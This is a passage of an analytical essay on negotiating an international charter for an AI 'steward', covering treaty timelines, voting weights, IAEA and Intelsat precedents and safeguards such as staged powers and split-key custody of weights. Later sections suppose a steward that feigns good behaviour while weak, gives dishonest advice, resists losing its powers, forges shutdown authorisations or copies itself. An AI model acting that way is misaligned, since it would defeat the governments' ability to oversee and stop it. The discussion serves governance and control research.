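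The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better guide to how long each stage of a great-power bargain takes. The United States and the Soviet Union took two years, from August 1965 to August 1967, to move from rival drafts to a shared one. The other governments then took less than ten months to amend and endorse it. If a steward's charter followed the same pattern, the United States and China would use up most of the negotiating time before anyone else saw a draft. They have begun talking about AI, but neither has put a steward on the agenda.

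### The failures missing from the table

The table includes only agreements that entered into force, and many never do. According to the Union of International Associations, only 138 of the 179 multilateral treaties deposited with the UN Secretary-General had entered into force by June 1968. Some of the other 41 were probably too recent to have done so, but the wait can last thirty years, as it has for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. An average based only on successes will therefore underestimate how long any of the three routes takes.

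The ratification column underestimates the total time most for amendments of the UN Charter, because the hard part comes before adoption. Going by that column alone, a steward's amendment would take two or three years. But the table has no row for proposals that stalled before adoption, such as the review conference and Security Council reform. Two of the successful amendments were quick to negotiate because they changed so little. A steward's amendment is much more like the proposals that are still stalled.

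Survival analysis can partly correct for missing failures because it can include treaties that are still pending. It estimates the chance that a treaty's wait will end in a given month if it has not ended already. *Seeking Domestic Approval* (Wüthrich 2020) used this method to study how long governments took to ratify 270 trade agreements concluded after 1990.

In the study closest to a steward's charter, *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties*, Onderco and Vignoli (2025) tested whether a treaty's legal design and a country's security situation affected how long the country took to ratify treaties from 1976 to 2020. States were slower to join treaties with a high degree of obligation, though some other forms of legal strictness were associated with faster ratification. A charter that obliged governments to carry out an AI's orders would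 be about as demanding as a treaty can be, whether it was written at the UN in New York, at a separate conference or between the United States and China. On this evidence, weakening the duty to obey might save more time than changing the forum.

*On the Path to Trade Liberalisation*, a study of how long trade agreements take to negotiate and ratify, gives some support for starting with fewer parties, since it recommends bilateral agreements over multilateral ones. It also finds that talks last longer when governments face more political constraints at home, and that deeper agreements take longer to come into effect. These last two findings suggest that a bargain over a steward would not be quick. An American president would need approval from the Senate or Congress, and few agreements would reach deeper into domestic policy. Trade is an imperfect guide, because a country can sign different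 deals with different partners, while all the parties to a charter would share one steward.

### Applying a charter before it is in force

Drafters will want to shorten these intervals because AI is advancing quickly. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) estimated that the length of task leading models can complete is doubling about every four months. Treaty law allows some shortcuts, each of which lets states begin before everyone has consented. This is usually harmless, but a superintelligence that takes up its powers early may be impossible to remove.

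Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention, states can apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force if the treaty says so or if they agree to it in some other way. The United Nations' *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021) confirms that they can apply only part of the treaty. A state can stop applying it by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party, unless the states have agreed otherwise.

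Applying a treaty before it takes effect works well when done narrowly. When Chile ratified the landmine ban in September 2001, it declared that it would follow the ban itself immediately, although the treaty would not bind it for almost six months. In September 2013 Syria promised to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention at once, and inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October, two weeks before the treaty took effect there. Syria turned out to have concealed some of its weapons, but the early start left the other parties no worse off.

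Provisional arrangements can also last for decades. Governments began applying the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally in January 1948, and it never formally entered into force. The World Trade Organization replaced it 47 years later.

Provisional commitments can also be expensive. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors, in 1994 and applied it provisionally but never ratified it. In 2014 a tribunal ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos for breaches committed while the treaty applied provisionally. The tribunal rejected Russia's argument that its constitution did not allow a signature to bind it in this way without parliament's approval.

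Provisional application is suitable for restraints on states, but not for the steward's powers. The United States and China could provisionally apply a promise not to run a finished superintelligence and let inspectors verify it. If either changed its mind, the other would be roughly where it was before. Provisionally applying the steward's own authority would be reckless, because a state would have the legal right to end the arrangement by sending a notice but might be unable to exercise it in practice.

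Provisional application would also skip the stage at which a country decides whether it accepts the arrangement. *Delayed Ratification* (2011), a study of investment treaties, argues that ratification roots a commitment in a country's institutions and strengthens the domestic groups that favour it, which makes the promise more credible. A president who put a charter into effect provisionally would lose that support and give senators a good reason to vote against the treaty when it reached them.

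### Building the institution in advance

States can shorten set-up by appointing a preparatory commission, a temporary body that gets an institution ready while governments ratify its treaty. The UN's commission started work at San Francisco in June 1945 and spent that autumn in London preparing the first meetings, which is why the General Assembly could meet less than three months after the UN Charter took effect.

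The Rome conference set up a commission too. Delegates to the Preparatory Commission for the International Criminal Court (2000) spent most of March that year in New York working on detailed definitions of crimes, more than two years before the court existed. The United States took part in the work although it had voted against the statute. The high seas commission first met in April 2025, five months before the sixtieth ratification. Preparation does not remove all of the delay. The high seas agreement's secretariat was still unfinished when the agreement entered into force, according to IFAW's *High Seas Treaty enters into force, a historic leap for ocean protection*.

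A commission preparing for a steward could safely write tests, train inspectors and rehearse a shutdown on ordinary AI systems. This work would be useful even if the charter failed, and it would not give a machine any authority.

The commission should not train the steward itself. Unlike a court with no judges, a finished superintelligence with its hardware installed could be used as soon as someone switched it on. The state hosting it might do so in a crisis. Even if nobody did, governments that had not ratified would be deciding under pressure, because the machine would already exist and others would have settled its specification. A charter could reduce these risks by keeping the specification in draft until the full parties adopted it, and by forbidding the commission to hold the weights of any system above an agreed level of capability.

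### Lowering the threshold

A low ratification threshold saves little time if the treaty is popular. The landmine ban reached 20 ratifications on 18 June 1998, the required 40 on 16 September and 60 on 19 January 1999, according to the United Nations' record of the treaty, *Convention sur l'interdiction de l'emploi, du stockage, de la production*. A threshold of 60 would therefore have been met seven months later than a threshold of 20. A low threshold matters a great deal more for an unpopular treaty, because it lets a small group begin without persuading anyone else.

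The Limited Test Ban Treaty needed only three ratifications to enter into force, the fewest of any treaty in the table. This gave the three governments no power over other countries, because the treaty mainly restricted their own weapons and did not bind countries that had not signed. If a steward's charter had the same threshold, three governments could legally put the steward in office while more than 190 others were still deciding.

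Drafters can avoid much of this danger by letting a few dozen ratifications start the preparations but delaying the handover until both leading states have joined. The charter should also set a minimum interval between the last required ratification and the handover. Most treaties include a short pause like this. The high seas agreement allowed 120 days and the landmine ban more than five months, chiefly so that governments could prepare. A steward's charter might need a year or more, with any party free to leave before the interval ends.

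## Who is included, and with what say

States, and the people they govern, can take part in making a charter in five ways:

- a seat, which is the right to attend the talks and speak;
- a voice in the draft, which is a real chance to change the wording before other governments settle it;
- a vote on the text or, later, on the body that oversees the steward;
- a veto, which lets one state stop a decision by itself;
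- a share of the benefits, such as medicines the steward invents.

| | UN Charter amendment | Standalone treaty | US–China bargain first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat | All 193 UN members | Whoever the organisers invite | Two governments, until they open the talks |
| Voice in the draft | Any member may propose changes | Strongest for the core group that writes the first text | Two governments on the central terms, others on the rest |
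| Vote | One per state | Usually one per state | None for other states until a wider conference meets |
| Veto | The five permanent members, at ratification | Nobody under a two-thirds rule, everybody under consensus, and any state whose ratification the text requires | Both governments |
| Share of the benefits | Whatever the text grants | Parties, and outsiders if the text says so | Whatever the two governments offer |

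The UN route includes the most states but gives them the least equal formal powers. Fiji and France would each have one vote on an amendment, but only France could then block it by declining to ratify. A separate conference could treat the two as equals if its organisers invited both.

A seat and a vote don't guarantee much influence. The fifty governments at the 1945 San Francisco conference had both, but they could not change the Security Council veto. A state with no say can still receive benefits, but it depends on the goodwill of the states that have a say unless the charter makes its share irrevocable.

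### The UN's Global Dialogue

The UN already has a universal forum on AI, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. António Guterres said it gives "every country a seat at the table", according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, one of the Dialogue's two chairs, hoped it would "spark AI's San Francisco moment".

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Every UN member could attend, and 163 countries sent delegations, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The EU's diplomatic service counted more than 170 in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026). CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that more than 60 ministers attended, along with over 1,000 companies, universities, campaign groups and other organisations.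 The United States took part only at working level. It sent an adviser from the White House science office who spoke about adoption and economic growth, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

The forum could decide almost nothing. Its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), calls it a "platform to discuss" cooperation and allows it two days a year. Each session ends with a non-binding summary by the chairs. The resolution also excludes military AI, so a steward meant to keep the peace would fall largely outside the forum's remit.

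The chairs of the next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, have a slightly stronger task. They must consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance. Those understandings will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN declaration on technology. The General Assembly may also use that review to decide whether the Dialogue continues.

Governments found little common ground on substance in Geneva. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compared their statements and found that the EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights law, while the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. The most common theme was universal access to AI technology. Governments seem to agree more readily on sharing AI's benefits than on who should control it.

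The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the inclusiveness that makes a universal forum legitimate also makes agreement harder. That is plausible, but two days of talks with no decision to make are weak evidence for it. A smaller membership doesn't guarantee substantive commitments either. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026, but some experts at a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised thought the agreement contained no clear commitments.

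### How much each vote should count

Members of a forum that makes decisions have to agree on how to count votes. The table shows the combined vote share of the United States and China under four rules, and whether the two together could pass or block a decision that needs two thirds of the vote.

| Votes in proportion to | United States | China | Together | Could the two pass it alone? | Could they block it? |
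|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States (one each) | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% | No | No |
| Population | 4.2% | 17.3% | 21.5% | No | No |
| GDP | 25.7% | 16.8% | 42.5% | No | Yes |
| Computing power of the 500 largest AI supercomputers | About 75% | About 15% | About 90% | Yes | Yes |

The population and GDP shares use World Bank data for 2024. The world totals come from the World Bank's *Population, Total for World* (2026) and *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026). The national figures come from two rankings, *Most populous countries* (2026) and *GDP (Current USD)*. The computing shares are estimates by the UN's scientific panel on AI, as reported by Tanner and colleagues.

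With one vote per state, the United States and China, the two countries most able to build a steward, would have the same say as Nauru and Tuvalu, which have little more than 20,000 people between them. The 129 least populous UN members, a two-thirds majority, could adopt a charter even though less than a tenth of humanity lives in them. Weighting votes by population would fix this, but it would give the United States less than a quarter of China's votes, which the US Senate would be unlikely to accept. Even together, the two countries would need a large partner such as India to block a decision that required two-thirds of the weighted votes.

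If votes were weighted by GDP, the United States and China could together block any decision, but neither could do so alone. Without China, the United States would need only Germany and Japan to block one, while China would need at least five partners without the United States. The eleven largest economies, from the United States down to Russia, could pass a decision that all other states opposed. These figures convert currencies at market exchange rates. Adjusting for local prices would cut the combined US and Chinese share to roughly a third, which might not be enough to block a decision.

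Weighting votes by computing power would best reflect which states can actually deliver a steward, but it would let the United States pass anything alone, even if China objected. The distribution of computing power also creates a problem for a treaty that enters into force once states with 85 per cent of the world's AI computing power have ratified it. The United States would have a secure veto, but China's would be uncertain, because the states other than China might together just reach 85 per cent.

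Drafters can also adjust the majority required. At the International Monetary Fund, the United States has about a sixth of the votes, enough to block the most important decisions, which need 85 per cent. Under GDP weights, lowering the threshold from two thirds to 55 per cent would prevent the United States and China from blocking decisions together, since the other states have 57.5 per cent. Or a charter could require two majorities at once. The EU's member states pass most laws with the support of 55 per cent of governments representing 65 per cent of the population, which protects small and large countries from each other.

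### The argument for including everyone

The case for a universal forum has three premises:

1. A steward would govern everyone.
2. People whom an authority will govern should have a say in setting it up.
3. Only a universal forum can give all of them that say.

A steward with a general mandate would clearly govern everyone. If it only inspected data centres, it would give orders to a few governments and companies, though its failure to find a dangerous system could still harm people anywhere.

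That difference affects the claim that the governed should have a say, because political philosophers disagree about what entitles a person to one. Some hold that it belongs to those who must obey the decision, in which case an inspector's charter could justly have a fairly narrow set of founders. Others defend the all-affected principle, which holds that people should be able to influence any collective decision that affects their interests. The basic reason, according to Warren (2017) in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, is that having a say lets people shape their own lives and reduce the risks they face together, rather than being subject to forces they can hardly control.

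The political philosopher Robert Goodin wrote the best-known analysis of the principle, *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007). He started from the problem that a democracy cannot choose its first electorate by voting, because holding the vote would already require an electorate. Most countries base their electorates on history and borders. Goodin thought shared interests were a better basis, since they explain why it usually makes sense for people who live near one another to decide things together.

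He then showed that the principle, taken seriously, gives nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. The electorate cannot be limited to the people a decision actually affects, because who is affected depends on the decision, and the decision depends on who votes. It must therefore include everyone whom any possible decision might affect.

Critics treat that conclusion as a reason to reject the principle, since it seems absurd for a farmer in Peru to vote on parking in Oslo. It is much less absurd for the farmer to vote on a steward's charter, which could change the farmer's life. Goodin also suggested that a smaller group could decide without a worldwide vote if it were barred from decisions that harm outsiders, or had to compensate them. Sixty states could then set up a steward by themselves if it had no means of acting against anyone else, though that would be hard to guarantee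 with a superintelligence.

Limiting what voters can decide would be useful even with a worldwide electorate. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), Goodin argues that ideally anyone could vote, but that democracy itself requires some limits on what they may vote on. A charter could therefore forbid even a unanimous conference to take away later generations' right to change the steward's mandate.

The all-affected principle doesn't settle whether votes should be equal. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby consider one rule that gives people more votes on a decision the more it affects them, and another that gives everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions as they like. Under the first rule, a poor country that came to rely on the steward for its hospitals might deserve more votes per person than a rich one, and computing power would not in itself justify more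 votes.

The claim that only a universal forum can give everyone a say is the weakest of the three premises. A universal forum might fail to agree on anything, and whoever built the superintelligence would then govern without a charter. A farmer in Peru could then have less say than a smaller forum would have given. Defenders of universality can answer that this assumes the smaller forum would succeed, and that its members would have little reason to protect people who had no part in it. The second answer is strongest where a mistake may be permanent, because outsiders could not count on joining later to correct it.

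### A coalition of democracies

Forethought argues for a smaller group, preferably a coalition of democratic countries with fixed and weighted votes. It is writing about the project that builds the first AGI, in case that project becomes a de facto world government, but the argument applies equally well to a steward's charter. Forethought holds these views weakly, and claims only that the chance of a world government makes such a coalition more attractive than it would otherwise be.

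Its main argument is that pushing hard for global democratic control might end in no international project at all, because the United States would have to give up a lot of power. The United States might then go ahead alone, and the result could be close to autocracy.

Forethought also thinks that most of the gain in moral diversity comes from avoiding rule by one person. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a hundred-million-fold increase, while going from several hundred million to eight billion is about a tenfold one. It adds that even representing all eight billion would leave out future people, who make up most of those affected.

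This is a sound reason to fear autocracy more than a narrow coalition. As an argument for leaving people out, it relies too much on measuring inclusion in multiples. By that measure, going from one dictator to a junta of ten is worth as much as adding most of humanity to the coalition. The people of rich democracies also share many assumptions, so they probably represent less variety than you would expect from their numbers. The billions left out could also object that the arrangement was unfair, even if it happened to reflect their values.

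A more controversial argument comes from a survey of 24 countries, in which 64 per cent of respondents thought a strong leader or the army could govern their country well. In the countries most likely to join the project, the figure was 31 per cent. But a poll about government at home is poor evidence of how a country's delegates would vote on a global council, and even 31 per cent is worrying for a coalition meant to prevent autocracy.

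The case for fixed votes is that, after AGI, a state might increase its population very quickly by recognising digital minds as citizens or by raising children with artificial wombs and robots. Older institutions never had this problem. If votes followed population and other states did not grow, a state with 5 per cent of the world's people could block decisions requiring a two-thirds majority after its population doubled four times, and pass them alone after six doublings. Weighting votes by GDP would have a similar flaw, since the state with the best AI might also have the fastest-growing economy.

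Forethought also wants the votes weighted, because with one vote per state, around a hundred small countries would each have at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. It admits that fixed weights could become very unfair as populations change, so it proposes an interim arrangement that states must renegotiate after a set number of years. A steward's charter could require the same, although a state that gained from the original weights would have a strong incentive to delay the new talks.

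The main objection is that a coalition of democracies leaves out China, one of the two states the charter must bind. A treaty among democracies would create no duties for China, which could go on building its own superintelligence. Forethought warns that outsiders might steal model weights, skimp on safety or attack the project. To prevent this, it would offer them large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty. But China would have to believe those assurances from a coalition that might soon be strong enough to break them with impunity. If the coalition became that strong first, it would no longer need China's consent, but it would then be ruling China by conquest rather than under a charter China had accepted.

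Intelsat, Forethought's preferred precedent, has the same weakness. It ran the first global satellite network and gave member states votes according to how much they used the system, as *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* explains. It worked well, but the Soviet Union stayed out and set up a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971. Two satellite networks could operate side by side without much danger, which may not be true of two superintelligences.

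Someone, probably the United States, would also have to decide which countries count as democracies. The existing US coalition on chips and AI supply chains, Pax Silica, chooses partners for other reasons. Tanner and colleagues list Kazakhstan, which few observers would call a democracy, among the countries that joined in June 2026. A country could also stop being democratic after joining a coalition of democracies. The coalition would then have to expel a government with a fixed share of the votes, or accept that not all its members were democracies.

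### Can states speak for their peoples?

All these arrangements assume that a government's vote is its people's vote, but the UN has never required governments to represent their people. The Khmer Rouge kept Cambodia's UN seat for years after Vietnam drove them from power in 1979, first alone and then in a coalition, although their rule had killed well over a million Cambodians. By most counts, more than half of the world's people now live under governments they have no realistic chance of voting out.

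Elected governments may have different priorities from their citizens too. Before the Geneva session, the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions, and IT-Online reports that governments were the only group to rank building up countries' AI capacity first. Most other groups put safety first. This difference is a reason to ask the public what it wants, but it does not establish the answer, because the non-government submissions came from organisations and individuals who chose to write.

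Excluding undemocratic governments would not solve the problem, however. Chinese citizens cannot choose their leaders, but those leaders would still resist a steward that favoured American interests at China's expense. If the conference excluded them, China's 1.4 billion people would lose even that protection.

A citizens' assembly could give ordinary people a voice in the draft. Organisers choose members by lot so that the group resembles the wider population, and the members hear from experts, discuss the subject and make recommendations. Ireland held one on abortion in 2016 and 2017, and in May 2018 two thirds of voters accepted its advice to remove the constitutional ban. In 2021, a Global Assembly of a hundred people chosen by lot from around the world discussed climate change, but governments had not promised to follow its advice, and it had little visible effect on that year's climate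 summit.

An assembly of 1,000 people drawn in proportion to population would have about 178 members from India, 173 from China and 42 from the United States. It could review a draft of the steward's specification and reject passages it could not understand, which would help meet Rost's requirement that citizens be able to assess a steward's reasons. But members from authoritarian countries might fear punishment for what they said, and whoever picked the assembly's experts would influence the result. To have real influence, the assembly would need governments to promise to answer each recommendation publicly before adopting the text.

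A popular vote would give people something closer to a veto. The nearest precedent is Switzerland, whose constitution requires a referendum before the country joins certain international organisations. Joining needs a majority of both voters and cantons. Swiss voters rejected UN membership by about three to one in 1986, then approved it in March 2002 with 54.6 per cent in favour and the cantons split 12 to 11. Few other countries have held a referendum on UN membership.

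Referendums would be hard to arrange in the two countries that matter most. Neither the United States nor China has ever held a national one, and nobody could be confident that a vote in China was free. A yes-or-no vote also gives voters no say over particular clauses, and governments have bypassed rejections before. French and Dutch voters rejected a constitution for the EU in 2005, but two years later governments put most of its contents into the Lisbon Treaty, which they ratified without another referendum in either country. A charter that required referendums would have to forbid governments from reviving a rejected text without another vote.

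## Combining the routes in sequence

States can use the three routes one after another. In the main sequence, the United States and China first agree on core terms, such as who writes the steward's specification and who can shut the steward down. An open conference then turns those terms into a treaty, which creates an international body to run the steward. That body signs a relationship agreement with the UN, setting out what it reports and how the two organisations work together. If UN members want the steward's orders to bind every state, they can later amend the UN Charter.

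This order begins with the governments that could deliver a steward, but most other governments would not see the central terms until they were nearly settled.

The stages would have to follow one another quickly. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States and China halted work towards superintelligence, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A bargain over a steward would face a similar deadline, and even the landmine ban, which was unusually quick, took two and a half years.

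### How the International Atomic Energy Agency began

On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and plutonium to a new agency, which would make them available for peaceful uses. He hoped the transfers would shrink the American and Soviet stockpiles.

The State Department gave the Soviet ambassador an outline of the plan in March 1954. Moscow wanted states to renounce nuclear weapons first, and its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, warned that the plan would spread bomb material around the world. On 1 May the United States replied that it would create the agency with or without the Soviet Union. Early in 1955 the United States began drafting a statute in Washington with Britain, France and five countries that produced uranium. Fischer, the agency's historian, writes that these eight meant to set up the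 agency before inviting other states to join.

The Soviet Union changed its mind on 18 July 1955 and offered the agency 50 kilograms of uranium-235. In February 1956 it joined the drafting group along with Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India, and the twelve governments finished a new draft in eight weeks. India devised the rule for the agency's board. It gave seats to the five countries most advanced in nuclear technology and to the most advanced country in each region that the five did not cover. Nine of the twelve drafters could therefore expect to keep their seats indefinitely.

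Eighty-two states met in New York on 20 September 1956 to settle the final text. The twelve states that wrote the draft had also written the conference's rules, which required a two-thirds majority for amendments and gave delegates only eight working days to propose them. The twelve mostly defended their draft together, but Bechhoefer and Stein, who had both worked on the American side of the negotiations, report in *Atoms for Peace* (1957) that about half of the amendments put to a vote passed. Most of the proposals came from states that had taken no part in the drafting. Those states won wider rights of discussion and recommendation for the agency's General Conference, where each member has one vote, but the board kept most of the power to decide.

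Thailand proposed a clause that would let a state ask the agency to inspect any of the state's own nuclear activities. Cynical delegates wondered why a government would request this. The clause mattered far more than delegates expected, because it later became a legal basis for inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The agency's statute could not take effect until three of five listed powers had ratified it. The United Nations' *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1957) records that twenty states had ratified by 19 July 1957, but the Soviet Union was the only listed power among them. The United States, Britain, France and Canada ratified on 29 July, and the statute took effect that day.

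By then the UN relationship agreement was almost ready. A preparatory commission had been negotiating it since the General Assembly authorised talks in January (UN General Assembly, *Draft Relationship Agreement Between the United Nations and the IAEA*, 1957). The agreement took effect on 14 November and recognised the agency as working "under the aegis of the United Nations" (United Nations, 1957). The agency reports to the Assembly every year and must notify the Security Council of questions within the Council's competence. Moscow had proposed the link to the Council, where it had a veto.

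None of this required amending the UN Charter. The UN General Assembly's *Resolutions Adopted Without Reference to a Committee* (1957) lists the relationship agreement alongside a resolution from a month earlier, in which the Assembly again postponed a conference to review the Charter.

The sequence took just under four years, but most of Eisenhower's plan did not survive it. According to Fischer's *Looking back*, he had four main tasks in mind for the agency, and by 1957 none was likely to be carried out soon. The two superpowers kept their stockpiles. Eighty-one governments signed the statute, but it required very little of them. A state that joined only had to pay its share of the costs, and it had to admit inspectors only if it accepted the agency's help. The precedent is therefore encouraging for a steward that offers technical help or inspects willing states, but it is much weaker evidence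 of whether governments would accept one that gives orders.

### Two other orders

Other states could write an open treaty first and invite the leading states to join later. This would give smaller countries a real say in the central terms, but the leading states might ignore the treaty or demand that its members rewrite it.

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea illustrates the second danger. It was adopted in 1982 by 130 votes to 4. The United States voted against it, mainly because of the rules on deep-sea mining. By late 1993 the convention had the 60 ratifications it needed to take effect, but hardly any came from industrialised countries. Before it took effect in 1994, governments rewrote the mining rules and guaranteed the United States a seat on the seabed authority's council if it joined. Germany, Japan and others joined, but the US Senate has never approved the convention. The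 parties to a steward's charter could likewise give up the charter's best safeguards to attract a leading state and still not get that state's ratification.

States could also begin with a UN Charter review conference, which might agree on principles, such as the need for an international mandate, before anyone drafted the steward's charter. Every UN member would have a voice while the ideas were easiest to change. But a conference on the whole UN Charter would probably spend much of its time on the veto and Security Council seats. The leading states might lose years waiting for it. If they didn't wait, a company might finish a superintelligence before the conference had agreed on any principles. A short declaration from the General Assembly could supply the same principles sooner.

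### Intelsat's interim agreements

Founders can also split a stage in two by agreeing on temporary terms and promising to replace them. The members of Intelsat did this with their satellite network.

Congress created a private company, COMSAT, in August 1962 to build the network with other countries. Within a month, the US government decided to keep the UN and developing countries out of the talks because it expected the Soviet Union to cause delays and developing countries to ask for one vote per state. In August 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements, as Forethought recounts.

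Votes depended on each member's use of the network, which members estimated from their international telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1 per cent of the votes. When a new member joined, the founders gave up votes in proportion to their shares. But newcomers could hold no more than 17 per cent in total, so the American share could not fall below 50.5 per cent.

The United States still could not decide everything alone. On fourteen important matters it needed the support of members with another 12.5 per cent of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent between them, so at least one European country had to agree. On certain matters, including budgets and launches, the extra support needed fell to 8.5 per cent if members could not agree within 60 days, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not block it permanently.

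European governments accepted these terms because they were temporary. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so Europe would be in a stronger position later. The interim agreements required the United States to call a conference to negotiate definitive ones, which opened in February 1969. After two more sessions and a compromise proposed by Japan and Australia, governments agreed on the text in May 1971.

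| | Interim agreements, 1964 | Definitive agreements, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| US share of votes | 60.1% at first, and never below 50.5% | At most 40%, however much it used the network |
| Manager | COMSAT | Intelsat itself, after a transition that ended in 1979 |
| Separate regional networks | Not allowed | Allowed under an agreed procedure |

The promise was stronger than most promises of review because it required a conference. The UN Charter provided only for a vote on whether to hold one. The IAEA's statute did the same for the agency's fifth annual session, and its members decided against a review. The weakness of the 1964 agreements was that if the definitive terms weren't ready by the target date of January 1970, the interim terms would stay in force until they were. The definitive terms came three years late, and the United States kept its majority in the meantime.

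The United States also had practical reasons to keep its word. The network was useless without ground stations in other countries, and it needed radio frequencies allocated by an international body in which each state had one vote. Its majority on Intelsat's committee did not give the United States either of these.

### Keeping an interim steward interim

Forethought proposes that states renegotiate control of the first AGI project after a set number of years, and cites Intelsat as a precedent. It argues that designing a good world government is very hard, and that people will do better after more thought and with help from advanced AI. Its *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* therefore aims to avoid locking in major decisions where possible.

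This is a good reason not to write a permanent charter now. But whoever controls the steward during the interim period may be able to refuse to renegotiate. The American lead in satellites was shrinking, whereas a lead in AI might grow, especially if the steward helps to build its own successors. Forethought accepts that the United States might then be less willing to give up later influence. A government might also readily promise to renegotiate because it expected to be too strong by then for anyone to enforce the promise.

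The steward could also influence the new talks without anyone openly breaking a promise. If delegates took its advice on redesigning the institution, they would be relying on a machine whose specification the interim board controlled. They might vote to keep the existing arrangement and never know whether the advice had been honest. West Germany's founders wrote the Basic Law in 1949 as a provisional constitution, and Germans kept it after reunification because it had worked well. The steward's supporters would say that their interim charter had worked well too, and outsiders might have no good way to check.

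#### Widening powers in steps

A charter could start the steward with a small job and require a new ratification before each increase in its powers. Scher and colleagues propose similar stages for their own agreement, which would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>. A steward's first job might be to check the records of such runs. Later it might settle disputes over inspections, and only after that give orders to governments.

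The atomic agency's powers grew in stages. In 1957 it could inspect mainly the projects it had helped and those that states offered for inspection. From 1970, the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliged its non-nuclear members to accept inspections of all their peaceful nuclear activities. This obligation applied only to states that chose to join the treaty. The United States had also ratified the agency's statute on the understanding that it would leave if members adopted an amendment that the Senate had refused.

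The early steps need no technical breakthrough, because an ordinary AI system with limited access could check records, and its operators could turn it off. The problem is deciding when to move beyond these steps. A system with bad aims might behave well while it was weak so that states would trust it with more power. Ten years of accurate record-checking would therefore be poor evidence of how a superintelligence would act once it could overrule governments. Better evidence would require a reliable way to find out what such a system is trying to do, which researchers do not have.

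#### Joint custody of the weights

The parties could encrypt the steward's weights and divide the key among several governments. The cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to do this in 1979. If any three of five governments are to be able to recover the key, a computer hides it in a quadratic curve:

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *ax* + *bx*²

The number *s* is the key, and *a* and *b* are random. Each government receives one point on the curve, at a value of *x* other than 0. Anyone with three points can work out the curve and find *s*, but two points give no information about it. In practice, the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number. Any three governments can therefore unlock the weights, and any three can keep them locked by refusing to take part. If the only governments were the United States and China, both would have to agree before the steward could start.

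The mathematics is sound, but it protects the weights only while they are stored. A computer has to decrypt them to run the steward, and the government that hosts the computer may then be able to copy them. The parties would need chips that the host could not open or alter undetected, and proof that nobody had kept a copy from the original training. Nobody has shown that such chips would withstand a determined state with years of physical access. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends a dedicated project to develop technology for verifying AI agreements, which suggests that much work remains.

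Joint custody also makes it easier to keep the steward from starting than to stop it once it is running. The drafters could require the chips to receive a new authorisation every week, so that governments could stop the steward by withholding the authorisation. This would work only if the steward could not forge the authorisation, persuade officials to issue it, or copy itself to other machines.

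#### Automatic lapse

If a mandate lapsed on a fixed date unless the parties renewed it, delay would end the legal authority of the steward's controllers, reversing the rule in Intelsat's interim agreements. Officials who kept carrying out the steward's orders could then face legal challenges in the United States and in any other country whose courts took the charter seriously.

An expiry date works less well once people depend on an institution. The General Assembly created UNRWA, its agency for Palestinian refugees, as a temporary body in 1949. It has kept renewing the agency's mandate because the refugees still need its schools and clinics and governments have not agreed on a replacement. If a steward ran power grids or hospitals, governments might keep renewing its mandate for the same reason.

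The drafters could reduce this pressure by having an expired mandate revert to its previous level. A steward that had been giving orders would go back to inspecting, and services that relied on it could continue under human managers. Governments would need to keep those managers trained and rehearse the handover regularly. But the fallback would still depend on taking powers away from a superintelligence that might resist, which is the same unsolved problem as shutting it down.

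On this evidence, an interim charter is a reasonable way to govern a limited system. Widening the system's powers in steps is the most useful of these protections because states can apply it while they still have control. Once the steward has general authority, joint custody and automatic lapse depend on technology that does not yet exist.

### One sequence from signature to UN Charter

Suppose the United States and China sign a common draft, and 160 states then attend a conference on it. The resulting treaty needs 60 ratifications, including those of the United States and China. A UN Charter amendment comes last. The table lists the handover separately because the drafters would have to decide where it belongs in the sequence.

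| Consent point | What it requires | Who can stop it | What would be hard or impossible to undo afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two signatures | Both presidents sign | Either president | What each government has learned about the other's laboratories |
| Conference majority | 107 votes, if all 160 states vote | Any 54 states | The bargain behind the text, which any major change would reopen |
| Ratification count | 60 states, including both leading states | 34 US senators, if all 100 vote, or China's party leaders | Any sharing of weights or technical secrets that the treaty requires before the handover |
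| Handover | Whatever tests and votes the charter sets | The states or officials that the charter names, and probably the states that host the hardware | Possibly the steward's authority itself |
| UN Charter amendment | Adoption and ratification by 129 states, including all five permanent members | Any permanent member, or any 65 states | The new text, which would be just as hard to amend unless it contained an easier rule |

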